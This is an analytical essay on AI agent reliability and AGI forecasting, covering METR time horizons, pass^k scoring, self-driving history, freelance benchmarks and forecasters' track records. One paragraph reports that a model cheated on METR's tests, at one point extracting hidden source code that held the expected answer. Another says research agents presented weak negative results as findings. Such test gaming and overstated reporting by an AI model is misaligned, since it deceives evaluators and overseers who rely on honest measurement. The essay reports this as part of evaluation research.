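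Opus 4.5 therefore failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, given how well it did on long ones. The discrepancy grows at higher levels of reliability. Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but METR's curve, if extended that far, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

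Ord changed his mind about the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution. It has an extra parameter for whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. A value of 1 means a constant risk, and lower values mean a falling one. Hamilton found about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better on very long tasks than his formula predicts and worse on short ones. He also called the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give very different values.

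But a falling curve doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose that the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails 28% of one-hour tasks. Lengthening tasks from ten hours to eleven reduces its successes by only 7%, because nearly all the ten-hour tasks it can still complete are easy ones. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with task length, even though it is constant within every task.

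*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations, however precisely researchers measure it. Repeated runs can help tell them apart. If every task has a constant failure rate, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a task exactly as often as it succeeds once on a similar task twice as long. In METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded twice in a row more often than that. This suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

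Zhao's result depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a long task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result could also mean that human time is only a loose guide to how difficult a task is for an AI system. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

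The formula is still useful as a rough explanation of why reliability falls as tasks get longer. It isn't accurate enough to work out from a 50% horizon how long a task someone can safely delegate.

### Why METR distrusts its longest readings

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and people have completed just five of those under timed conditions. METR estimates the length of the other 26. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take four.

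Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon, which is the headline figure. When a strong model fails at a few very easy tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's analyst tried changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

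A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and almost all of the drop came from removing a few machine learning problems of a kind the model seems to be good at.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the affected attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

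Even an exact time horizon would be weak evidence about whole occupations. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed for the human comparison were skilled but new to each project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

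### The same task several times

A 50% success rate can describe two different systems. One always succeeds at the same half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of success on every task. The first is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

Current agents fall between the two. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

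*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that acts for a shop or an airline and deals with a simulated customer. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes to a database. The paper introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task c times in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts.

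For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%. There are 15 ways to choose four of its six successes and 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, so its pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, is 15/70, or 21%. A more common score in programming tests, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This agent's pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, any four attempts must include a success. Pass@k suits someone who can check the answers and keep the best, but a shop that can't check them before the customer does needs pass^k.

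GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the test came out, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. With a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed just 2% eight times in a row, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. The model is long out of date, but the method is still useful for any agent that can be run more than once.

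Succeeding repeatedly under identical conditions is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures. Some test whether an agent copes when a tool stops responding, or when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Others compare an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. The researchers tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had improved much more.

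One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A system that improves from a 10% success rate to 50% therefore scores as less consistent, although any user would prefer the newer version. Part of the slow progress in reliability could come from models that have begun to succeed at a task but still often fail. This is a weaker explanation for the results on stated confidence and rephrased requests.

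### Self-driving cars: 25 years from demonstration to service

Driving is the best-documented example of what it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable service. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2% of the roughly 2,850 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and brakes throughout and steered for the other 50 miles or so.

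A taxi like this would still need a driver on every trip, because nobody knows in advance when the remaining 1.8% will come. The owner would save no wages at 98%, and perhaps none at 99.9%. Most of the economic value arrives only when the car can run without a driver on board, so driving can improve steadily for years with little commercial return.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best entrant covered a little over seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's came first. In November 2007 six vehicles drove among other moving cars and completed a course through the streets of a disused air base. The races showed rapid progress on harder problems, but DARPA had closed the roads and kept pedestrians away.

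Several companies set dates for self-driving cars in the 2010s. In September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous vehicle for ride services in 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

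The predictions by Ford, Zimmer and Musk did not come true by their dates. Whether Brin's did depends on its wording. In April 2017 Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, began giving rides to members of the public in Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a service with nobody behind the wheel to the general public there in October 2020, eight years after Brin spoke and 25 years after the drive across America.

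Waymo's cars did improve between 2015 and 2020. Google told California's regulators that its test drivers had taken over about once every 1,200 miles in the period up to November 2015. For 2020, Waymo reported about one takeover every 30,000 miles, or 25 times the distance. Companies chose where to test and which takeovers to report, so the figures are only a rough guide. Even so, a system can become many times more reliable in five years and still be unready for most roads.

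Each further reduction in failures took so long partly because rare failures are hard to find. If a problem occurs every 1,000 miles, a test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet it about 1,000 times a year, which gives engineers plenty of examples to study. If it occurs every ten million miles, the fleet will meet it about once a decade. But if there are 1,000 different problems that rare, such as a mattress falling from a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, one of them will occur every 10,000 miles on average, and fixing any single one will barely change that rate.

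Proving safety takes even longer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If engineers changed the software substantially in the meantime, they could not be sure that the earlier miles still counted. Simulations help, but engineers can simulate only the problems they have thought of or seen.

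Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, and by the company's own analysis they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. Americans together drive that far in about 20 minutes, so there is still too little evidence to compare death rates.

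Driverless taxis work only in areas that their operators have chosen and mapped, and the cars request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but so many of them sent staff requests for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked the street, and the company suspended its service. Each car had handled dark lights before, but the designers had not prepared for hundreds of cars meeting them on the same evening.

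Software agents need not take as long. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent in a day, the failures seldom injure anyone, and a programmer can undo many of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the horizon method to driving and other fields, and reports similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizon lengths. The history of automated driving is most relevant to work in which errors are serious, rare or slow to be discovered, like much of medicine, law and management.

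### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that people had already been paid to do, whereas many tests use tasks that researchers designed to be easy to score. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI.

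An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare this work with what the paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

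The best agent at the launch scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Eight months later the top score was 16%, or about 38 projects, The Decoder reported. The score had risen more than sixfold, so the first result was soon out of date as evidence that agents couldn't do freelance work. The best agent still fell short of the professional on 84% of the projects.

This is far below what one might expect from METR's horizons. Ord's formula predicts that an agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 61% of 11.5-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models may differ and the projects vary in length, but most of the gap probably comes from the work itself. An architectural drawing has no automatic test that an agent can run until it passes, so the agent has to look at its own drawing and notice errors such as a door that opens into a wall.

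A high score on the index would not show that agents could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. In ordinary freelance work, a client may not know what she wants until she has rejected a draft. Future scores may also partly reflect training on similar projects.

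### Two research questions

AI research is an especially important kind of unprepared work because many five-year claims assume that AI systems will soon speed up their own development. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using two papers that researchers had written but not yet published. The agent received each paper's central question without its methods or findings. It couldn't have memorised the answers or looked them up, and the papers' own authors were the people best able to judge its work.

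One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access.

The authors rejected both papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

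The agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as findings. A reviewer objected that going from a few unsuccessful attempts to a general conclusion was "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use.

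Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps doesn't describe this kind of failure well, because almost every step worked. An agent that carried out every step perfectly would still produce a poor paper if it chose the wrong steps.

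The researchers helped the agents by fixing a bug in the harness, granting a 24-hour extension and asking for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't suggest any ideas. A later run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI system's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. Most educated adults couldn't write a paper for a leading conference either, so the result is more relevant to claims that AI will automate research than to whether a system matches an ordinary person. It is useful evidence about those claims because it separates engineering, which the agents could do, from the judgement that directs it.

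### More code, and a few more releases

Programming is where AI agents are most widely used, and the gap between doing tasks and finishing products shows up there too. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan summarised their findings in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

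A calculation shows how both figures could be true. An increase of 180% means programmers produce code 2.8 times as fast. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work of a release, and design, review, testing and discussion make up the rest. If only the coding speeds up, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% as long as before, and programmers can put out 30% more releases. The 36% is only an illustration, but as in radiology, speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole.

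Downloads are a harder test to pass, because they depend on whether anyone wants the result. But they might stay flat even if the programs improved, because users have limited time to try new software and may take months to discover a useful release. The study is therefore good evidence that activity is a poor measure of output, but weaker evidence that the extra code has little value.

The strongest example on the other side is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written most of it in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 AI agents rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days. Rewriting a program of that size by hand would normally take a team many months. Thousands of small decisions have to fit together for the result to run, so an agent that could do only short, isolated tasks would be of little use.

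But the agents had much more guidance than those in the research experiment. The old program defined what the new one should do in almost every situation, and its large collection of tests could expose a mistake within minutes. People had chosen the job and had to decide when the new version was good enough to rely on. The 11 days measure elapsed time, not the hours engineers spent giving instructions, reviewing code and sorting out failures. If the port needed only an hour of supervision a day, it would suggest that a company could leave agents to do the next one alone, but not if it needed a whole team.

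## How forecasters and sceptics have scored

Reliability tests measure only existing systems, so how far to trust a claim that AGI will arrive within five years also depends on how well forecasters have predicted AI progress before. Nobody can score their AGI dates yet, because they share no test for AGI and most of the dates are still in the future. But forecasters have also made narrower predictions, such as the best score on a mathematics test in a given year, and many of those can now be checked.

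### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which people estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. If no AI had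 reached the gold standard by then, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 10% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she rounds down to zero, it is 0.10, and if she exaggerates to 30%, it is 0.13.

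One very poor score doesn't prove that a forecaster reasoned badly, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 attempts. Distinguishing poor judgement from bad luck takes many questions.

### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about high-level machine intelligence and 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported the results, pointed out that many of the milestones were forecast to be reached within ten years and so would test how reliable the experts were. Political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study, but the paper gave some grounds for hope, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics had been remarkably regular.

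In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared the median forecasts for the milestones with what had happened. The table shows some of those forecasts, along with the answers from AI Impacts' 2022 repeat of the survey.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
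| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

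Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 forecast and six that came later, and found the accuracy astonishing. His full table is slightly less favourable to the forecast, with six milestones early, two on time and eight late, including five that had not happened.

Of the 32 medians, 15 were exactly 2026, a round ten years after the survey, including those for all six milestones that came early. Many respondents may simply have meant "about ten years".

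The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had reached at least three, including the poker milestone, before AI Impacts sent out the survey. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five more, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

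Alexander's explanation is that people name a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. The habit happened to produce good answers in 2016 but not in 2022.

The forecast about theorems may turn out to be the worst. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic announced in November 2026 holds up, an AI system will have helped prove a result far beyond the usual standard of a top journal, 40 years before the date the researchers gave in 2016. However, the milestone requires a machine to produce the proof by itself, and a mathematician also worked on this one.

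### What the panels missed

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have been resolved so far. Four of those 38 were about AI performance on the olympiad, MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (the exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
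|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records underestimated it most. Their four mistakes are related, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

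Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology too. The same people were too hopeful about green energy. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 (the superforecasters' median), but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

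The Forecasting Research Institute found another underestimate in the panel it surveys regularly. In late 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast.

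The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. An expert who forecast 14% was expecting about two to be solved. The panel's views have since moved toward the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

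### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group included many figures so that people could check the story against events. In early 2026, it graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

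They measured the pace of events as a percentage of the pace in the story, so at 65% a gain that takes 12 months in the story takes about 18 in reality. Their overall figure for 2025 was roughly 65%. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they did not want to dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by one of the project's 2025 curves, but at only 66% of the pace predicted by the originally published curve, which contained an error. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including one that agents would be impressive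 in hand-picked examples and unreliable in practice.

The authors graded their own forecasts, but they published the spreadsheet and reported that progress was slower than they had predicted. Their later estimates are higher, at closer to 75% of the predicted pace by the summer of 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. The project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) published an update with a title forecasting the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself, in 2027 "after all".

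### Public claims

Unlike tournament panels, people who make predictions in public choose their own questions. Jessica Taylor finds that they also err in the opposite direction. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she evaluated 12 predictions about 2025 and judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress.

Some of the failed predictions are familiar, such as Musk's that a machine would be smarter than any person and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Others were narrower, such as an X user's prediction that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 75% by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. Miles Brundage thought that AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025, which Taylor scored as likely false.

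Taylor warns that the sample is biased. People who make notable predictions about the next year or two are more likely than others to think that AI is about to do something impressive, and she picked the statements herself. Her results describe the kind of claim that gets attention rather than what most informed people believed.

A smaller list has the same bias and a similar result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 claims by September 2026, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the same two claims by Musk and Amodei, and a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The hit was the olympiad gold medal, which the list credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had only put the chance above 16%, compared with 8% from the researcher Paul Christiano, so "hit"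 overstates what he claimed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, whereas company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he thinks his own numbers were too low.

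### Two opposite errors, with exceptions

Forecasting panels tend to underestimate models' test scores, while people who predict the broad replacement of human work tend to name dates that are too early. Both errors can occur together because a model can pass a test years before anyone can give it the job that the test resembles, as happened with reading scans and the job of a radiologist.

Several forecasts, though, were too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that forecasters had overshot, though its analyst didn't think they should change their views much as a result.

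Timing may explain the difference, though this is a guess, with only two or three groups to compare. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, while those who made forecasts for 2025 had just seen a long run of rapid gains and may have expected it to continue on every test.

The survey respondents who overestimated SWE-bench scores underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, an exception in the other direction. Unlike a test score, revenue depends on customers finding the systems useful, so people can also be too cautious about real work. Amodei's forecast about code, which nearly came true at his own company some months late, fits Todd's rule much better than the idea that such forecasts are empty promises.

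### The sceptics' record

Sceptics seldom give dates, so many of their claims are as hard to score as Simon's "visible future". The table lists some of their claims that have a deadline.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: no program can play even amateur chess, and Simon's date for a computer champion is two years away | 1967 | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967; none beat the world champion until 1997 | Right about the champion, soon out of date about amateurs |
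| Taylor, 2023: models will still fail a simple word-arranging puzzle, or one much like it | 2025 | Reasoning models improved faster than she expected | Miss |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage | End of 2025 | Perhaps one, by Taylor's judgement | Hit |
| Marcus, 2025: household robots will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Due shortly | Open |
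| Chollet, 2025: the AI bubble will burst | End of 2026 | Due shortly | Open |
| Taylor G. Lunt, 2025: AI will not substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 | Depends on "substantially" | Open |

Dreyfus was describing the programs of his day, so strictly speaking he made no forecast about amateur chess. He was right to doubt Simon's deadline, which was missed by 30 years. But Deep Blue disproved his wider argument that good chess needs a human kind of attention that a searching machine lacks.

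Marcus's record is similar. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The next month Google described PaLM, a larger language model whose results indicated that more computing power still improved performance. Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates sharply earlier at about that time, according to Alexander. The essay set no deadline, and some of the faults it described, such as unreliability, have lasted. But its title was badly misleading if read as a forecast of the next four years.

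The sceptics' correct short-range predictions deserve less credit than they seem to. Most breakthroughs that could happen in a given year don't, which is why the rule of predicting no change did so well in the tournament. Suppose one of ten predicted breakthroughs occurs. A sceptic who gives all ten a probability of zero gets an average Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each 10% gets 0.09. The sceptic scores almost as well despite having ruled out the breakthrough that occurred. Marcus's claim about the ten tasks was also fairly safe, since three of them required prize-winning work.

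Long-range scepticism has done worse. Bar-Hillel correctly said that good machine translation was not near, but he was wrong that it would never come. Scepticism can also fail over a short horizon, as it did when superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance three years ahead.

### Events that arrive surprisingly early

Some of the evidence that AI outruns forecasts comes from checking the forecasts before their deadlines. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled as "yes" in any year until then but as "no" only at the deadline, so all the questions settled early are settled as "yes". Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event, and found that even she appeared to underestimate how likely events were when her record was checked too soon.

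Suppose that at the start of 2021 she gives a 40% chance to each of 200 events. Half have a deadline at the end of 2025 and half at the end of 2030. She is exactly right, and the chance is spread evenly over the period. At the end of 2025 her record looks like this:

| Deadline | Happened | Failed to happen | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| End of 2030 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

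Of the 120 events whose questions have been settled, 60 happened, or 50%, so the forecaster's estimate of 40% seems too cautious. Counting the 80 open questions as failures makes the opposite mistake, because it lowers the rate to 60 of 200, or 30%, and her estimate then seems too high.

The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it already has an answer. That leaves 40 of 100, which matches her forecast, but it discards 20 known results. It is better to ask for a probability for each year from the start, so that her 20% for the first five years of the longer questions can be checked against the 20 that happened.

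Lehmann found the same bias in real data from Metaculus. Of 2,018 settled questions, only 35 had deadlines after the day he collected the data, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its published record.

The correction changes how the milestone surveys should be judged. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the June 2023 count of "nine early and none late" could not have included any late milestones. Some evidence against the respondents remains. If they had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before their 10% dates, but eight did. The bias also doesn't explain why the poker victory was forecast for five years ahead when it had already happened three years earlier.

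The correction reverses the impression given by the 2016 survey. Nine of its milestones had median forecasts before 2023. About half of these should have been reached on time, but only poker was. Three were up to a year late, and five, including laundry and Angry Birds, had not been reached by June 2023. So the researchers were too optimistic about the milestones they thought were nearest. The six early successes that offset these misses in the overall score all came from forecasts that were not yet due. The 15 milestones with median forecasts of 2026 fall due this December, which will allow a much fairer test.

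The olympiad result has the same weakness, because forecasters had to predict a year and only a success could settle the question early. So does the LiveCodeBench result, which the institute announced long before the end of 2026. The tournament's other benchmark questions were about the best score by a set date, so they remain the cleanest evidence that panels underestimated progress.

### From test scores to AGI dates

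The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risks of the coming century and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were no more likely to be worried than inaccurate ones, so their record doesn't settle which camp to believe about AGI. It also doesn't show that skill on these questions fails to carry over to long-range forecasts, because nobody yet knows which long-range views are right.

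There are other reasons to doubt that good forecasting records carry over to AGI dates. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) stresses that experts write tournament questions to be unambiguous, which removes much of the messiness of real decisions. Predicting when AGI will arrive still involves all of that messiness, starting with how to define AGI.

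AI questions also seem somewhat harder to forecast than most, even when they are precise. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened, but their advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on questions in general. The smaller advantage may only mean that Metaculus asks harder questions about AI.

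A forecaster can get most of the parts right and still miss the date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when a company could afford to train a system with as much computing power as a human brain. Her median for AI that could do everything people can was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of her model, which found that she had come close on both spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and a 200% gain multiplies it by 243.

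The next large set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, but both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't, which would hardly distinguish the two groups.

Predicting test scores is easier than judging what they imply about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But two forecasters can predict the same scores and still disagree about AGI, with one naming a much later date because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires. They would be equally accurate on every benchmark question, so their record on those questions wouldn't show which of them was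 right about AGI.

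## How much a new claim should change one's mind

Someone who hears a new five-year claim needs a starting estimate that doesn't come from the claim. The simplest one uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded.

### A base rate from 70 failed years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

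For AGI, each year can count as a trial. If the yearly chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and for n + m failures it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the average for n + m failures by the average for n gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m years fail too. The chance of success within those m years is therefore:

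m/(n + m + 1)

After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next five is 5/76, or 6.6%.

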